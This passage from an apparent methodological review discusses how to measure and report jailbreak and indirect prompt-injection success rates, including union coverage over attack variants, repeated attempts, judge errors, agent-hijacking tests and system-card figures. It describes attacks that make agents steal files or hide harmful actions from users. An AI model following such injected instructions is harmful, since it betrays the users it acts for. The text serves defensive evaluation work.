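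A comparison of ASRs between two targets can also fail because of the judge, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time on each target and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognizes 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first target, but recognizes 90% and miscounts 30% on the second. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and attack.

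Chouldechova and colleagues also want new attacks to beat repeated sampling of the plain request whenever success means one hit in many tries. Repeating plain requests gave them an 83% success rate on Llama 2, close to the 88% that the earlier study had reported for its best jailbreak. Most of the other jailbreaks in that study scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so this doesn't show that plain repetition was better than those attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems are often impossible to correct later unless the researchers stored very detailed results.

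### Union coverage over variants

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measure how many requests at least one variant of an attack breaks. They call this union coverage:

UC = |S(1) ∪ S(2) ∪ … ∪ S(V)| / |P|

S(v) is the set of requests that variant v breaks, and P is the whole test set. Two attacks were tested on 100 HarmBench behaviors. In the first, another model rewrites the request over up to three rounds, following one of three templates. The second teaches the target model an encoding and has 36 combinations of settings.

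| Attack | Target | Mean over variants | Best variant | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, 3 templates, 3 rounds | Mistral-7B | 59.0% | 69% | 88% |
| Rewriting, 3 templates, 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B | 66.7% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding, 36 settings | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, 36 settings | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoding, 36 settings | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

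The ratio (best − mean)/best shows how far the best variant's success rate is above the average. For the encoding attack on Mistral-7B it is 0.80, so the best variant works about five times as often as the average one.

Union coverage differs from coverage over repeated draws because switching variants relies on different versions breaking different behaviors, while repeating one variant relies on randomness in the target or the prompt. Comparing union coverage with the best single variant mixes the two effects, because trying 36 variants also means making 36 attempts. Repeating the best variant 36 times would show how much of the rise from 81% to 100% comes from variety. Judge errors also accumulate across attempts. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses independently, 36 attempts would give a false coverage of about 30%, so the 43% on Llama is hard to interpret without human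 review.

An average over attacks can also understate the success of an attacker who can choose among them. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team behind *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested eleven encoding attacks on models that read images as well as text. Against the best single safety classifier, 66% of behaviors on one target and 82% on the other were broken by at least one attack, about four times the average for a single attack. When SemanticSmooth used ten altered copies instead of five, the average fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of behaviors broken by at least one attack rose from 81% to 83%. These changes are small enough to be chance, though they show that the two numbers can move in opposite directions.

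### Repeated attempts to hijack agents

Some of the clearest official evidence on repeated attacks concerns agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The "behavior" being measured is a harmful action by the agent rather than a harmful answer to the attacker.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated work environments. The attacks tried to make the agent do one of five things, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*,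 2025).

CAISI doesn't state how it combined the results of the 25 attempts at each attack, but the rise from 57% to 80% makes sense only if one success was enough, since averaging the results would have left the rate near 57%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The 80% therefore means some attacks had little or no chance of working, however often CAISI repeated them.

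In another test on the same model, the choice of attack mattered more than repetition did here. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for a new one designed for this model. CAISI also warns that an average over tasks can mislead, because stealing files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and also hide this from the user.

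| Model | Attempts | Success per attempt | Behaviors broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 12,000 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 19,600 | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

The other models' per-attempt rates fell between these two. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a separate account of the results, confirms that participants broke every model at least once.

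The attempts on Opus 4.5 work out to about 324 per behavior. If each had been an independent draw with a 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of behaviors would have broken, but only 35% did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the other behaviors were much harder to break, because human attempts aren't identical draws, for several reasons:

- Participants chose which models and behaviors to attack, so some behaviors got more attempts than others, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.
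- Participants saw the model's responses and could adapt, so the chance of success changed over time. On some models, successes came faster after people found an attack that worked widely. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on 21 of the 41 behaviors in the full competition.
- The judge scored an attempt only if the participant submitted it, and participants submitted about a quarter of them. The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.
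- The organizers removed exact duplicates, so the data leave out an attacker who sends the same text again. Repetition might have helped, since successful attacks didn't always work when the researchers reran them on the same model.

Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the attack success rate against agents that use tools. The interval is narrow because there were a huge number of attempts, but they covered only 18 tool-use scenarios, so it doesn't show how the rate would vary on other scenarios. Attackers in the competition also knew more about the agent's task than they usually would.

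### Success rates in system cards

A system card is a developer's document describing its tests of a new model. Anthropic's recent cards report prompt-injection results at several different attempt counts.

| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% with 200 |
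| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (2025), and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat's 2026 report on that model's card. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the last two rows from the July 2026 card for Opus 5. Only those two rows are directly comparable. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced its older benchmark after Claude models had nearly saturated it, so some or all of the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% is due to the change of test.

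Attack success can vary greatly with test conditions, even for the same model. None of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but the attack success rate was 78.6% with a graphical interface. Added safeguards reduced that rate to 57.1%.

The results for Opus 4.5 show why one extra budget may not be enough. If every attack had a 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, coverage would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Measured coverage was close to this at ten attempts (33.6%) but far lower at 100 (63%). The result at ten attempts therefore barely shows how much the chance of success varied between attacks.

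Opus 5's coverage of 2.0% at 15 attempts could mean anything from 2% to about 13% at 100 attempts, since later attempts add no more coverage on average than earlier ones. The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks, according to TechFeed. A card that uses stored attacks needs to state whether its 15 attempts repeat one attack or try different ones, since results from different attacks would be closer to union coverage.

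The Opus 5 card also gives results for other developers' models with 15 attempts, including 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these comparisons and helped develop the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes, so independent tests would be valuable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate browser test of 129 scenarios. By the calculation in the section on judge errors, this result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

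Other developers publish less than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared the documents available in mid-2026 and found that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks through connectors (links to outside services). Google published no prompt-injection result for Gemini 3.x, and Meta's test for its Llama models had no figures for repeated attempts. Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8 gave rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use.

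### What to report

A full report on a jailbreak defense needs the following:

- The per-draw success rate, with and without the defense.
- Coverage at several stated budgets, with and without the defense, for the same attack and behaviors.
- The number of successes for each behavior, which lets readers calculate both rates at any smaller budget.
- How the draws differed: whether the prompt changed, how random the target was, how many variants the attack had, and the share of distinct responses.
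- The judge, its instructions, and its false positives and false negatives for each target and attack.
- Intervals that treat the behavior, not the draw, as the unit.

Zhang and colleagues recommend several of these and add that a defense's success rate applies only to the exact combination of attacks tested. For example, SAGE's heavy losses on Llama-3.1-8B appeared only when the attack combined encoding with repetition.

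As an example, the table shows their results for SemanticSmooth on Gemma-2-9B under the fixed-encoding attack, with 100 behaviors and 100 draws per behavior. The intervals and averages are calculated from the published counts.

| Item | No defense | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|
| Per-draw success | 51.73% | 2.75% |
| Coverage, N = 10 | 82.0% | 18.5% |
| Coverage, N = 100 | 97% | 54% |
| 95% Wilson interval, N = 100 | 92% to 99% | 44% to 63% |
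| Behaviors with no success | 3 | 46 |
| Average successes per broken behavior | 53 | 5 |
| Source of variation | Target at temperature 1 | Target at temperature 1, and paraphrasing |
| Main judge | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| Judge's agreement with a person | Kappa 0.68, on 100 other responses | Kappa 0.68, on 100 other responses |
| Judge's error rate on these draws | Not measured | Not measured |
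| Coverage with WildGuard as judge, N = 100 | 93% | 94% |

A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that the defense stops 95% of successful attacks. The next two rows show that this protection shrinks as the attacker makes more draws. The interval shows that the benefit remaining at 100 draws is too large to be chance. But according to the second judge, the defense doesn't reduce coverage at all. Someone would have to read the flagged responses to settle whether SemanticSmooth protects these behaviors. The table also needs a note that the defense had an unfair advantage, because its internal judge saw the request without the encoding.

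### Costs

Testing 100 behaviors with 100 draws each takes 10,000 responses and 10,000 verdicts, 100 times as many as a single-shot evaluation. Running the undefended baseline as well doubles both counts. Some defenses also need several answers from the target for every draw. SemanticSmooth with five paraphrases needs five, or 50,000 in this example.

Stopping at the first success on each behavior, as an attacker would, can save many queries, but the record then doesn't show how often attacks succeed on each behavior. If a person later rejects that success, there are also no other draws to check, as happened to Hughes and colleagues.

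Checking the judge can take more work than running the target. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly flags fewer than one harmless response in 2,000, people would have to check about 6,000 harmless responses and find no false positives. Removing false positives from the coverage figure takes much less work. In the SemanticSmooth example, the judge flagged about 275 responses on 54 behaviors. A person could read each behavior's flagged responses until finding a real success, reading at most about 275 in all. This would not find successes the judge missed.

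With a fixed number of queries, the tester also has to choose between more draws per behavior and more behaviors. Spreading 10,000 queries over 500 behaviors instead of 100 would cut the standard deviation of a 50% coverage figure from 5 points to about 2.2. But each behavior would get only 20 draws, so the tester would have to forecast coverage at 100 draws.

The choice of budget can also make a defense look better. In the example above, SemanticSmooth reduces coverage by 77% at 10 draws but by only 44% at 100. A developer can make this harder to exploit by fixing the largest budget before the test, based on how many attempts the deployed system would allow, and publishing coverage at that budget and every smaller one. Reporting the smaller budgets needs no extra queries.
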